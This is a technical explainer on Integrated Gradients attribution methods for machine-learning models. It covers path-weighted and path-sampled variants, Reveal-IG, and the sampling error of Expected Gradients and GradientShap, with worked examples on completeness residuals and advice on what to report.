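In their experiment, Kamalov and colleagues use w(α) = exp(α), which rises from 1 at the baseline to about 2.72 at the input. For x₁·x₂ at (2,3) with baseline (0,0), g'(α) is 12α, and the integral of 12α × exp(α) is 12. The attributions are (6,6), twice the correct (3,3), and the residual is −6. Much of the excess arises because exp(α) averages 1.72 instead of 1. Dividing by that average reduces the sum to 6.98. The remaining excess comes from the greater weight on the end of the path, where the output increases fastest.

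In their experiment, Kamalov and colleagues explain a network that sorts brain scans into four levels of dementia. They clip and normalise the scores before drawing the maps, so the wrong total causes no visible problem. They report that the maps highlight clinically plausible regions, but give no numerical comparison with ordinary IG.

Two earlier methods also weight the path. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) introduces Left IG, which stops the integral once the output has reached 90% of its total change. This is equivalent to weighting the path by 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards. The attributions sum to 90% of the output change, so the user knows the residual in advance.

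In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) weight gradients by the slope of the output along the path, so that gradients count most where the output changes fastest. They state that their method keeps IG's axioms, including completeness and linearity, when the output never falls. Both of these axioms fail for a one-feature model. For F = x/2, with baseline 0 and input 1, the slope and the weight are both ½, so the attribution is ¼, while the output rises by ½. Doubling the model to F = x raises the attribution to 1, which is four times as much, whereas linearity requires it to double.

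### When weighted attributions still add up

Kamalov and colleagues say that path-weighted IG is complete only if w = 1 along the whole path. This is true if completeness has to hold for every model. For any other continuous weight, a one-feature model whose slope at α is 1 − w(α), with baseline 0 and input 1, has a residual equal to the integral of (1 − w(α))², which is positive.

Other weights can work for particular models, though. A linear model has a constant slope along the path, so any weight that averages 1, such as w(α) = 2α, gives the correct total and each feature's ordinary IG attribution. The weight 2α fails on x₁·x₂, where it gives (4,4) instead of (3,3).

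*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov et al.) adds a second case, in which the output changes only where the weight is 1. That case still doesn't cover the linear example, where the output changes everywhere and the weight is 1 only at the midpoint. The exact condition is that the integral of (1 − w)g' is zero.

Game theorists studied the same trade-off decades earlier. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) dropped the Shapley value's requirement that the players' shares add up to the whole gain but kept its other axioms, calling the resulting methods semivalues. For a large class of games with a continuum of players, every semivalue is a weighted integral of marginal contributions along the line from no participation to full participation. The weight must be nonnegative and average 1, because a semivalue must leave unchanged any additive game, which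 corresponds to a linear model. For example, 2α qualifies as a weight, and exp(α) qualifies once it is divided by its average.

Dubey and colleagues were interested in the prospects of playing different roles in a game, and for that purpose the shares need not add up to the total. One could similarly defend weighted attributions as a description of which features matter at a given stage of the path, but they would then no longer divide the output change among the features.

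### Drawing the baseline from the path

Path-sampled IG draws a position s between 0 and 1 at random and uses the point x' + s(x − x') as the baseline. It then averages the IG attributions over s. From that baseline, IG covers only the rest of the line:

IGᵢ(x; b) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫ₛ¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα

The gradient at position α enters this integral only if s is at most α. Averaging over the draws of s therefore gives path-weighted IG with weight w(α) = P(s ≤ α), the cumulative distribution function of s. Formally, this follows from writing the average as an integral over s and swapping it with the integral over α.

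If s is uniform, the weight is simply α. In the running example this gives

- x₁: 2 × ∫₀¹ α × 3α dα = 2
- x₂: 3 × ∫₀¹ α × 2α dα = 2

The attributions (2,2) sum to 4. The output along the path is 6s², which averages 2, so the sum equals F(x) − E[F(B)] = 6 − 2, as expected-baseline completeness requires. Measured against the original baseline x', the residual is E[F(γ(s))] − F(x') = 2 − 0 = 2, where γ(s) is the sampled point.

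Ordinary IG is the case where s is always 0. If s is always close to 1, the baselines nearly equal the input and all the attributions shrink towards zero.

Any non-decreasing weight that starts at or above 0 and ends at 1 corresponds to some distribution of s. Left IG's weight does not qualify, because it drops from 1 to 0. The exponential weight qualifies after division by e, and it corresponds to a baseline that equals x' with probability 1/e (about 37%) and otherwise lies between x' and the input. The dementia maps are therefore e times the average of IG over such baselines.

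Although path-sampled IG is a special case of Expected Gradients, it still gives zero attribution to a feature with the same value in x and x', because every sampled baseline also has that value.

Path sampling also brings back the saturation failure that IG was designed to fix. For the saturating model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 5, the output rises only in the first fifth of the path, where the weight α is at most 0.2. Uniform path sampling gives an attribution of 0.1, compared with 1 for ordinary IG. At an input of 50, the attribution falls to 0.01. These attributions are small because most of the sampled baselines already produce an output of 1, the same as the input does.

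The reference value E[F(γ(s))] also depends on the input. For F(x) = x₁·x₂, this value is 2 at the input (2,3) and 1/3 at (1,1), so the attributions for the two inputs are measured from different reference values.

### Faster than sampling baselines

The link to path weighting makes the method efficient to compute. Sampling m baselines leaves a typical error proportional to 1/√m, and each baseline requires its own path integral. Kamalov and colleagues instead use a single right-hand sum, multiplying the gradient at each point by the weight there. For a smooth model, the error of that sum shrinks as 1/m, and the sum takes no more computation than ordinary IG.

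In the running example, the error in each attribution is about 0.31 with 10 gradients and 0.03 with 100. Sampling baselines gives a typical error of 0.28 with 10 baselines and 0.09 with 100, even if every path integral is exact. In the paper's test, on a sigmoid function of three variables, the weighted sum's error was orders of magnitude smaller than sampling's for the same number of gradients.

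The shortcut works because all the baselines lie on one known line. When Expected Gradients draws its baselines from the training data, each baseline has a different line, so a single weighted sum cannot replace the average.

### Less noise or smaller numbers?

The main claim for path-sampled IG is that it is more stable. Kamalov and colleagues model each feature's gradient along the path as a smooth signal plus white noise, which has the same strength everywhere and is uncorrelated between points. The variance of an attribution is then proportional to the integral of w(α)². This integral is 1 for ordinary IG and ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3 for uniform path sampling, so path sampling reduces the variance to a third.

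They tested this on a linear, a quadratic and a sigmoid function, each with three variables. They added noise with variance 1 to the gradients and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. The variance of the attributions fell from about 0.0099 to 0.0033 for the linear function, and the ratio of the lower variance to the higher was between 0.334 and 0.339 for all three functions.

This agreement gives no information about the functions, because the noise was added after differentiation and contributes the same variance for any function. The IG variance of about 0.01 is the variance of an average of 100 independent draws. The test confirms the formula for white noise, but it doesn't show that the gradients of a trained network behave like white noise.

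A smaller variance also doesn't help if the attributions shrink with it. Dividing every attribution by 10 cuts the variance to a hundredth without making the explanation more reliable. On a linear model, uniform path sampling halves every attribution, so the squared signal falls to 1/4. The noise variance falls only to 1/3, so the standard deviation of the noise grows by about 15% relative to the signal.

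Whether the relative noise rises or falls depends on where along the path the slope is largest:

| Attribution | IG | Path-sampled IG | Relative noise compared with IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| x in a linear model F = x, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 times |
| x₁ in x₁·x₂, from (0,0) to (2,3) | 3 | 2 | 0.87 times |
| x in the saturating model, from 0 to 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.8 times |

Path sampling helps in the second row because the slope in x₁ grows in proportion to α, as the weight does. For a linear model, a weight must average 1 to give correct attributions, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality any such weight that isn't constant has a higher noise variance than ordinary IG. For example, rescaling the weight to 2α restores the correct attributions but raises the noise variance to 4/3 of IG's.

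Counting all of this variance as error also has a conceptual problem. In a one-feature model, the exact IG attribution is F(x) − F(x'), however much the slope fluctuates between x' and x. If noise in the slope changes that attribution, it also changes the difference between the two outputs, and a complete attribution should change by the same amount.

### The noise in real networks

Kamalov and colleagues cite *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) for the idea that gradients fluctuate like noise. That paper finds gradients resembling white noise, but in untrained deep networks without skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it). In these networks, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. With skip connections and suitable rescaling, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number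 of layers. Balduzzi and colleagues add that the effect "should decrease during training".

Correlated noise weakens the case for path sampling. In the extreme case where the noise is the same at every point on the path, uniform sampling cuts the noise variance to 1/4. On a linear model, the squared signal also falls to 1/4, so the relative noise does not change.

It also matters where the noise is. Kamalov and colleagues argue that path sampling filters out noise near the baseline. Miglani and colleagues found that in trained image classifiers the trouble is mostly at the other end. They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs and an all-zero baseline, and split each path at the point where the output had covered 90% of its change:

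| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of the split | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of late attributions relative to early ones | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes, early part | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes, late part | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The late part accounts for only a tenth of the output change. Its attributions are larger than the early part's, but they mostly cancel in the sum. Miglani and colleagues measure size by the length of the attribution vector and sensitivity relative to that length, so shrinking all the attributions would not improve the sensitivity figures. When they deleted pixels in order of attribution, the early part's ranking separated important from unimportant pixels better than the late part's on all three networks. *FRInGe* likewise describes the later steps as mostly noisy or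 weakly informative when the output saturates early.

Uniform path sampling gives more weight to the late part of the path, which is the opposite of what these results support. On a path that splits at 0.28, the average weight is 0.14 in the early part and 0.64 in the late part. If the output never falls along the path, the attributions on Inception-v3 would on average sum to at most 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1, or about 35% of the output change. This is a prediction from the published averages, since Kamalov and colleagues did not try path sampling on a trained network. But on present evidence, the claim that path sampling gives more stable explanations of image classifiers is probably wrong.

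### Paths through probability distributions

Reveal-IG, the method in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replaces each point on the path with a probability distribution over inputs. The first distribution is broad and contains little information about the input, and later ones gradually narrow around it. Reveal-IG attributes the change in the model's average output along the path.

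Let z be an input drawn from the current distribution, and let θᵢ be the parameters that describe the distribution of feature i. The attribution is

aᵢ = ∫ ∂E[F(z)]/∂θᵢ dθᵢ

where the integral runs along the path. The completeness proof is the same as before, with E[F(z)] in place of F:

Σᵢ aᵢ = E_end[F(z)] − E_start[F(z)]

For images, each colour value of each pixel has its own independent Gaussian distribution, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. After the usual normalisation of pixel values, the path starts at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and ends at mean xᵢ and, by default, standard deviation 0.25. Both parameters change along the path, so a pixel's attribution is the sum of the contributions from the change in mean and the decrease in standard deviation.

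For F = x² at x = 2, the average of z² is μ² + σ², which rises from 1 at the start to 4.0625 at the end. The attribution is 3.0625, with 4 from the change in mean and −0.9375 from the change in variance. At x = 0 the mean doesn't change, but the variance still contributes −0.9375, because learning that x is 0 lowers the expected output. Unlike path-sampled IG, Reveal-IG can therefore assign a nonzero attribution to a feature at its baseline value.

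For the function x₁·x₂ at the input (2,3), the average output is μ₁μ₂ regardless of the spread. If the two means move in a straight line, Reveal-IG gives attributions of (3,3), the same as IG.

### How the gradients are estimated

A program cannot compute E[F(z)] exactly for a neural network, so it estimates the value from samples. In the image version, it draws standard Gaussian noise ε, sets z = μ + σε, and uses backpropagation to find how F(z) changes with μ and σ.

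If ε stays fixed in this sampling, z moves from the noise image ε to the slightly noisy photograph x + 0.25ε, and the formula adds up the model's gradients along that path. Reveal-IG for images is therefore an ordinary path attribution with a random baseline and a random input, averaged over ε. Its attributions sum to E[F(X)] − E[F(B)], the same total as when SmoothGrad averages IG. The paper distinguishes Reveal-IG from methods that average over sampled paths on the grounds that it integrates an expected response. For Gaussian distributions and a continuous model, both approaches give the same attributions.

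Averaging over noise turns a jump in F into a smooth rise in E[F(z)], but this estimator still misses the jump because it relies on backpropagation. Its attributions for an image model with hard expert routing would therefore leave a residual.

The version for tabular data avoids the problem because it needs no gradients of the model. It draws each feature separately from values in the training data, and favours values close to the observed one. A value at squared distance dᵢ from xᵢ gets its frequency in the data times exp(−dᵢ/τᵢ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lowering the temperature τᵢ concentrates the distribution around xᵢ. Differentiating these probabilities gives

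∂E[F(z)]/∂τᵢ = Cov(F(z), dᵢ) / τᵢ²

so the program only needs the model's outputs. If outputs tend to be lower for values far from xᵢ, the covariance is negative, and lowering the temperature earns the feature a positive attribution.

This works for tree ensembles, for which IG gives only zero attributions. In the earlier example F = x₁ + 5·[x₂ > 0.5], suppose x₂ is above 0.5 in half the training data and the input has x₂ = 1. As the distribution narrows, the probability that the bracket equals 1 rises from about ½ to about 1, so x₂ gets an attribution of about 2.5.

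### The completeness gap

The paper checks its sums with a completeness gap:

|Σᵢ aᵢ − (E_end[F(z)] − E_start[F(z)])|

This is the absolute residual for the quantity that Reveal-IG integrates. It can be reduced by using more steps along the path, which lowers the quadrature error, and more samples per step, which lowers the random error in the gradients. The two average outputs in the formula are also estimates, so they need enough samples.

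An ablation measures how much computation is needed to close the gap, using a ResNet-50 on eight ImageNet images and a small network on 20 examples of California house prices. These samples are small, so it is worth repeating the check on a different model. For images, the main experiments use 50 steps with 10 samples per step, or 500 gradients per explanation. For tabular data, they use 40 steps with 40 samples per step. Explaining an image takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.165 seconds for IG with 50 steps. On a bike-rental dataset, an explanation takes about 1.5 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long as IG.

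The path ends at an average over noisy copies of the input, so the attributions would not account for F(x) itself even if the gap were zero. In the x² example, F(2) is 4 and the end value is 4.0625, a difference of −0.0625. Only narrowing the final distribution reduces this difference, however many steps and samples are used.

However, narrowing the final noise distribution can make the attributions worse. The paper compares final standard deviations from 1/256 to 1 on ResNet-50. One of its measures restores and removes pixels in order of their positive attributions and tracks the target class score. This measure was 0.234 at a standard deviation of 0.25 but only 0.124 at 1/256, where the end value should be closest to F(x). The attribution maps also became less focused below about 1/8. An adaptive version chooses, for each image, the largest noise level that keeps the average score at or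 above 95% of the clean score. This limits the shortfall at the end point to about 5% of the clean score, apart from sampling error.

The starting value can also depend on the input. For tabular data, the path starts from a distribution with 99% of each feature's full entropy, a measure of how spread out its values are. This distribution is already shifted slightly towards the input, so E_start[F(z)] differs a little from one input to the next, whereas SHAP's base value is the same for all inputs.

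*FRInGe* also plans its path in a space of probability distributions, but these are the model's predicted distributions over classes rather than distributions over inputs. It changes the input image step by step toward one to which the model gives every class the same probability, then adds up gradients along this sequence of images. The final image is the baseline, so each input has its own.

The search may stop before the prediction is even. If it does, the attributions still sum to the difference between the outputs at the original image and at the image the search reached, apart from quadrature error. *FRInGe* therefore reports the residual separately from how far the final prediction is from even. Limiting how far the image could move in each step typically reduced the residual but left the final prediction further from even.

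## Sampling error and how to check a random-baseline attribution

Programs that compute Expected Gradients usually sample the baselines, and many evaluate the gradient at only one random point on each path. This sampling adds random error to the attributions, so their sum can differ from F(x) − E[F(B)] even if the code is correct. In this section, a draw is one sampled baseline together with the point or points sampled on its path.

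### Two residuals

Let bⱼ be the baseline in draw j and Sⱼ the sum of the attributions from that draw. The paired residual compares the sum with the output change from that same baseline:

rⱼ = F(x) − F(bⱼ) − Sⱼ

The population residual compares the average of n draws with the average output over the whole baseline distribution:

R = F(x) − E[F(B)] − (1/n) Σⱼ Sⱼ

Paired residuals test whether the program computes each path correctly. They would look fine even if it used the same baseline every time. The population residual also depends on whether the program has drawn enough baselines, and from the right distribution. The two are linked by

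R = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ + [(1/n) Σⱼ F(bⱼ) − E[F(B)]]

The bracket is the error in the average output of the sampled baselines. In the running example, x₁·x₂ at (2,3), the baselines (0,0) and (2,2) are equally likely. Suppose a program integrates every path exactly but draws (0,0) three times out of four. All its paired residuals are 0, but the sampled baselines have an average output of 1 instead of 2, so the population residual is −1. Using more points on the paths would not change it.

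### How large the random error is

The cheapest draw uses one baseline and one uniformly random position α. Its sum S is the slope of the output along the path at α. S varies because the baseline varies and because the position varies, and the law of total variance separates these effects:

Var(S) = Var(E[S | B]) + E[Var(S | B)]

For a fixed baseline, averaging S over α gives the output change, F(x) − F(B). F(x) does not depend on the baseline, so the baseline part of the variance is Var(F(B)), which is the same for every input and can be estimated without gradients. The path part is the variance of the slope along a path, averaged over baselines. It is zero only if the output changes at a constant rate along almost every path.

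| Baseline | Slope at α | Mean over α | Variance over α |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 12α | 6 | 12 |
| (2,2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The means 6 and 2 have a variance of 4, which is the baseline part. The variances 12 and 0 average to 6, which is the path part. A single draw therefore has a variance of 10.

With n independent draws, the population residual has a variance of 10/n. The averaged paired residual has a variance of 6/n, because subtracting each baseline's own output removes the baseline part. At n = 5, the standard errors are about 1.41 and 1.10, which are large compared with a true total of 4. Reducing the standard error of the population residual to 0.04, or 1% of the total, would take 6,250 draws.

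Ordinary IG converges much faster than Expected Gradients. From the baseline (0,0), a right-hand sum with 500 steps is off by 0.012, while 500 draws of Expected Gradients leave a standard error of 0.14. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the same difference on an image classifier, where after 500 samples the IG total was closer to its target than the Expected Gradients total was to its own.

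The standard error of the total has to be computed from the sums Sⱼ. In the example, the attributions of x₁ and x₂ have one-draw variances of 3.75 and 1.75, which add up to 5.5. The one-draw variance of the total is 10, because the errors in the two attributions tend to go in the same direction. GradientExplainer in the SHAP library takes 200 draws by default, which would give the total a standard error of 0.22 here.

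### What GradientShap computes

Captum's version of Expected Gradients, GradientShap, takes only five draws by default. According to Captum's source code, it handles each input as follows:

1. Make five copies of the input and add Gaussian noise to each. The default noise level is 0, which leaves the copies unchanged.
2. Pair each copy with a baseline drawn at random from those the user supplied.
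3. For each pair, pick one uniformly random position on the path, compute the gradient there, and multiply it by the difference between the copy and the baseline.
4. For each pair, subtract the output change from the sum of the attributions. This delta is the paired residual with the opposite sign.
5. Average the attributions over the five pairs, but return the five deltas separately.

A run on the running example might look like this:

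| Baseline | α | Attributions | Sum | Output change | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.9 | (5.4, 5.4) | 10.8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| (0,0) | 0.4 | (2.4, 2.4) | 4.8 | 6 | −1.2 |
| (2,2) | 0.3 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 0.7 | (4.2, 4.2) | 8.4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| (2,2) | 0.8 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | (2.4, 3.2) | 5.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

This code is correct, even though one delta is 4.8. Captum's documentation says that the output change "must be very close" to the sum of the attributions, but that is true of the average over many draws, not of a single draw. From (0,0), the delta is 12α − 6, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −6 and 6. Taking more samples shrinks the signed average of the deltas, but not their typical size. The average of their absolute values stays near 1.5 however many draws the program takes.

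Users have to average the deltas themselves. GradientShap relies on a general-purpose wrapper, NoiseTunnel, whose documentation describes the delta as a mean over the noisy copies. But the wrapper's code on Captum's site only joins the deltas into one list. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* explains that users can average the deltas for each input and gives the line of code for it.

The example on that page may mislead people about how large a delta to expect. It applies GradientShap to the same small ReLU network as the IG example, with four draws for each of two inputs, and all eight deltas are at most 0.0405 in absolute value. The baselines are within a few thousandths of zero, so any ReLU that switches usually does so in about the first 1% of the path, after which the gradient is constant.

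All eight deltas are also zero or negative, although their expected value is zero. In this network, every ReLU has a negative weight in the output being explained, so the slope can only fall along the path. A draw from the short stretch near the baseline could have a large positive delta, and such draws bring the average back to zero, but eight draws will probably all miss that stretch. The same can happen in a real network with a short, steep rise in its output, and the standard error computed from a few draws will then be far too small.

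Adding noise to the input changes the target to E[F(X)] − E[F(B)], where X is the noisy input, as also happens when SmoothGrad averages IG. The deltas don't reveal this change because the code measures each one against the output at the noisy copy, so they still average to zero. Attributions meant to add up to F(x) − E[F(B)] need the noise left at 0.

### Check each pair before averaging

tangermeme's tutorial on a DNA-binding model shows what goes wrong when the check comes too late. It uses DeepLIFT, which obeys the same sum rule as IG but has no random path position, so each pair of input and reference should match to within rounding error. One late check has already come up: Captum applied a correction for DNA letters before computing its deltas, which made correct attributions look wrong.

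The tutorial then removed the correction and tried to compute the deltas by hand, but they were still too large. DeepLIFT produces a multiplier for each feature, comparable to IG's average slope, and the attribution is the multiplier times the feature's change from the reference. The deltas were too large because Captum had averaged the multipliers over all 20 references, and the tutorial multiplied that average by the change from each reference.

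The running example shows why this fails, even with exact integrals:

| Baseline | Average slopes on its own path | Change in features | Correct sum | Sum using the averaged slopes (2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1.5, 1) | (2, 3) | 6 | 8.5 |
| (2,2) | (2.5, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |

The correct paired residuals are both 0, but the averaged slopes give −2.5 and 0.5. When the tutorial replaced the 20 references with 20 copies of one reference, averaging made no difference and the deltas fell to nearly zero.

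Checking each pair also revealed a real error. The model has a second output, a profile of 1,000 numbers along the DNA sequence, which a custom layer condenses into one number. DeepLIFT needs special treatment for every nonlinear operation, and each library keeps a list of the operations that get it. The custom layer was on neither list, so both libraries treated it as linear. The deltas for the 20 references ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. Both libraries returned equally wrong attributions, but only tangermeme issued a warning. Adding the layer to tangermeme's list reduced every delta to at most 0.0000008.

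The error was hard to see in the plots because the wrong attributions still highlighted a plausible binding site. They also highlighted a weaker version of the site, but the corrected attributions did not. The predicted profile showed at most a slight response to the weaker site, which supports the corrected attributions.

Knowing the rounding error on the hardware in use helps in judging whether a small delta matters. In the tutorial's test, the deltas were below 0.0000002 on a CPU but as high as 0.00009 on a GPU. In 64-bit arithmetic, they fell below 10⁻¹⁵ on both. tangermeme's rule of thumb is that a missing layer usually gives deltas above 0.01, and rounding gives 0.001 or less.

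### Many baselines or full paths

With a fixed number of gradients, a program can sample one point for each of many baselines or integrate the full path for fewer. Suppose it has G gradients and spends m of them on each baseline, at independent random positions. In the running example, the variance of the total is then

(4 + 6/m) / (G/m) = (4m + 6)/G

This is lowest at m = 1. Extra points on a path reduce only the path part of the variance, while every new baseline reduces both parts. For 100 gradients:

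| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 baselines, 1 random point each | 0.100 | 0.32 |
| 50 baselines, 1 random point in each half of the path | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| 10 baselines, 10 random points each | 0.460 | 0.68 |
| 10 baselines, exact path integrals | 0.400 | 0.63 |

Placing one point in each half of the path does slightly better than using a single point, because the two points can't land in the same half. Ten exact paths are still much worse than 100 single gradients, because ten baselines leave a variance of 4/10 however accurately the program integrates.

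Full paths are better than single-gradient draws for finding bugs. Suppose a bug adds 0.5 to the total of every path. With 100 single-gradient draws, the averaged paired residual has a standard error of 0.24, so the bug would shift it by only about two standard errors. One accurately integrated path would reveal the bug. It makes sense to test the code on full paths from a few baselines, then use most of the compute on single gradients from many. If the distribution contains only a few baselines, as in the example, integrating the path from each one avoids sampling error altogether.

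Choosing the baselines more carefully also helps. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) replaces independent draws with kernel thinning, an algorithm that selects a small set of points whose distribution closely matches that of the full data. The explanations in its tests were more accurate and varied less, and it lists Expected Gradients among the methods that could benefit. The gain would come from reducing the part of the variance due to the baselines. In the running example, using each baseline for exactly half of the draws cuts the variance from 10/n to 6/n.

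### A language model with 128 references

Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) had to abandon single-gradient draws to get accurate totals in *XU-RS*. They study language models that answer four-option medical questions and give each answer a lower and an upper probability. They attribute the difference between these probabilities, which they call credal width, to the question's tokens, using other questions as baselines. Credal width lies between 0 and 1.

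They first ran GradientShap without noise on four synthetic questions. Increasing the number of draws barely changed the token ranking, with a median rank correlation of 0.995. But the median residual was 0.065, far above their limit of 0.01, and the attributions at different numbers of draws differed by a median of 16%, so the stable ranking was not evidence that the values had converged.

They then switched to IG in 32-bit arithmetic, integrating each path separately and checking its residual before averaging. For one question with 128 references, they used 512 points for 123 of the paths and 2,048 for the other five. The absolute paired residuals averaged 0.0040, within their limit of 0.01, and the largest was 0.0245, within their limit of 0.05.

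The final calculation used 73,216 gradients, not counting trial runs and checks. Using 2,048 points on every path would have taken 262,144, but Achara and colleagues did not run that calculation, so its accuracy is unknown. Refining the five paths took only 12% more gradients than using 512 points on every path. Paired residuals make this kind of selective refinement possible because they identify the paths that need more points, which the deltas from single-gradient draws can't do.

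These checks provide little evidence about whether 128 references are enough. Achara and colleagues measure the residual against the average width of the references they sampled, so it doesn't reflect any difference between those references and the rest of the training data. In their larger experiment with Llama-2-7B, which used 1,024 references and 1,024 draws, the token rankings still did not agree closely enough between repeated runs. Averaging the attributions from three separate sets of 1,024 references met their criteria, but some of the comparisons shared references, which makes agreement more likely.

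### What to report

Four results let a reader judge both the path calculations and the choice of baselines:

1. **The average baseline output, E[F(B)], and its standard error.** If possible, run the model on every baseline in the distribution, which needs no gradients and makes the sampling error zero. Otherwise use N baselines drawn separately from those in the attribution, and divide the standard deviation of their outputs by √N. Reusing the attribution's own baselines makes the population residual identical to the averaged paired residual, so it no longer tests the choice of baselines.
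2. **The sum of the attributions and its standard error.** Compute one sum per baseline and divide the standard deviation of these sums by the square root of the number of baselines. If each path has several points, average them first, because points on the same path are not independent draws. Standard errors for the individual features are worth reporting too.
3. **The averaged paired residual and its standard error.** Keep the signs when averaging. If the program integrates full paths, also give the largest absolute residual, since errors on different paths can cancel in the average.
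4. **The population residual and its standard error.** If E[F(B)] comes from N separate baselines, its sampling error adds to the variance, which in the running example becomes 10/n + 4/N.

For the five draws in the GradientShap table, with standard errors estimated from the draws themselves, the report would be:

| Quantity | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average baseline output | 2 | 0 |
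| Sum of attributions | 5.6 | 1.75 |
| Averaged paired residual | −1.2 | 1.07 |
| Population residual | −1.6 | 1.75 |

Both residuals are within two standard errors of zero, so there is no sign of a bug. But the total is too uncertain to be useful, and the program needs many more draws. If the averaged paired residual were several standard errors from zero after those draws, it would be worth checking for a bug, a jump in the output or altered gradients. If only the population residual were that far from zero, the attribution and the average output probably used different baseline distributions.

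## What the average baseline output means

An Expected Gradients score describes why the output for one input differs from the average output over a comparison group, the population that supplies the baselines. In the running example, x₁·x₂ at (2,3) with equally likely baselines (0,0) and (2,2), the output is 6 and the group's average output is 2. Of the difference of 4, x₁ contributes 1.5 and x₂ contributes 2.5.

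This reading differs from the one Sundararajan and colleagues intended for IG, which starts from a single neutral input. The average output may not be the output of any baseline in the group. In the example, one baseline has an output of 0 and the other an output of 4, so neither has the average output.

If the inputs come from the same distribution as the baselines, each feature's scores average to zero over the group. IG from b to x is the negative of IG from x to b, so the pairs cancel. In the example, (0,0) gets scores of (−1,−1) and (2,2) gets (1,1). Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, simulated a million inputs to a model with two features and found averages of 0.00 and 0.00. This result holds for any distribution for which the averages exist, though Hentschel attributes it to the symmetry of the data. A ranking of features over a whole dataset should therefore use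 the average absolute scores, which were 1.78 and 0.80 in the simulation.

### The group sets the question

Hentschel gives two examples of questions that call for a narrower group of baselines. To explain why a lender rejected an application instead of accepting it, the natural comparison is with accepted applications. To explain how a newborn girl's predicted adult height differs from the benchmark for girls, the baselines should all be girls.

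Suppose a model predicts adult height as 164 cm, plus 13 cm for a boy, plus half the amount by which the parents' average height exceeds 170 cm. A girl whose parents average 176 cm has a predicted height of 167 cm. If half of all newborns are boys, and parents average 170 cm for both sexes, her scores are:

| Comparison group | Average output | Score for sex | Score for parents' height | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
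| All newborns | 170.5 | −6.5 | 3 | −3.5 |
| Girls | 164 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Both explanations are correct, because she is short for a newborn but tall for a newborn girl. Sex gets no score in the second row because every baseline in that row is also a girl. Similarly, a black baseline image gives black pixels no score, which is a problem when those pixels matter. Here the effect is intended, because the second row is meant to compare her only with other girls.

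For example, a medical model may predict a risk of 0.30 for a patient, which is 0.10 above its average prediction for a clinic's patients and 0.25 above its average for healthy people. If nearly everyone at the clinic smokes, the attribution method will assign little of the first difference to smoking, but it may assign much of the second to smoking.

### Probabilities and logits

The average also depends on the scale of the output. For example, a model might output a probability of 0.8 for an input, and 0.5 and 0.99 for two baselines. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), so the baselines have logits of 0 and 4.60.

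| Scale | Average over baselines | Output for the input | Total of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.745 | 0.80 | 0.055 |
| Logit | 2.30 | 1.39 | −0.91 |

The average logit of 2.30 corresponds to a probability of about 0.91. The logit scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, so the very confident baseline raises the average. The same input is therefore above average on one scale and below average on the other, and the total of its scores changes sign between them.

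Hentschel prefers logits because the classifier's output is additive on that scale, whereas probabilities saturate. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) also applies IG to the logit. Hentschel's reference is the logit of the average probability, not the plain average logit. Here the average probability is 0.745, so the reference is 1.07. Hentschel then reweights the baselines until their average logit matches the reference, which takes weights of about 77% and 23% for these two baselines. The input is then 0.31 above the reference, so its total attribution is positive again.

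### When the average is a base rate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a population, such as the share of borrowers who default. E[F(B)] equals the base rate if the output is a probability, the baselines represent that population, and the model's average prediction matches the observed frequency. A model can meet the third condition and still make poor individual predictions. Logistic regression with a constant term and no penalty on its coefficients meets this condition exactly on its training data.

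The second condition often fails in medicine. If 1% of people have a disease but developers train the model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, its average output on baselines from the training set will be about 0.5. If the baselines come only from healthy patients, the average will be the model's mean predicted risk for healthy people, which isn't the base rate either.

For a regression model, the counterpart is the average outcome. Hentschel trained a network on the logarithms of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The average log price in the training data was 12.014, and the 1,000 baselines for Expected Gradients had an average prediction of 12.002. In dollars, that is a gap of about 1%. The prediction for a house with average features was 11.948, which is more than 6% too low. (Converting an average log price back to dollars gives the geometric mean, which is below the ordinary average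 price.)

### Fixed and moving zero points

If the baseline distribution is the same for every input, all the scores are measured from the same zero point, so the totals for inputs x and y differ by exactly F(x) − F(y), whatever the distribution.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) uses a shared baseline to look for discrimination in credit models. It compares the attributions of an applicant with those of a similar applicant who differs in a protected attribute such as sex. With different baselines, a gap between the two could come from the baselines alone. If the gradient for feature k is roughly a constant w, the shared baseline drops out of the comparison:

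w(xₖ − bₖ) − w(yₖ − bₖ) = w(xₖ − yₖ)

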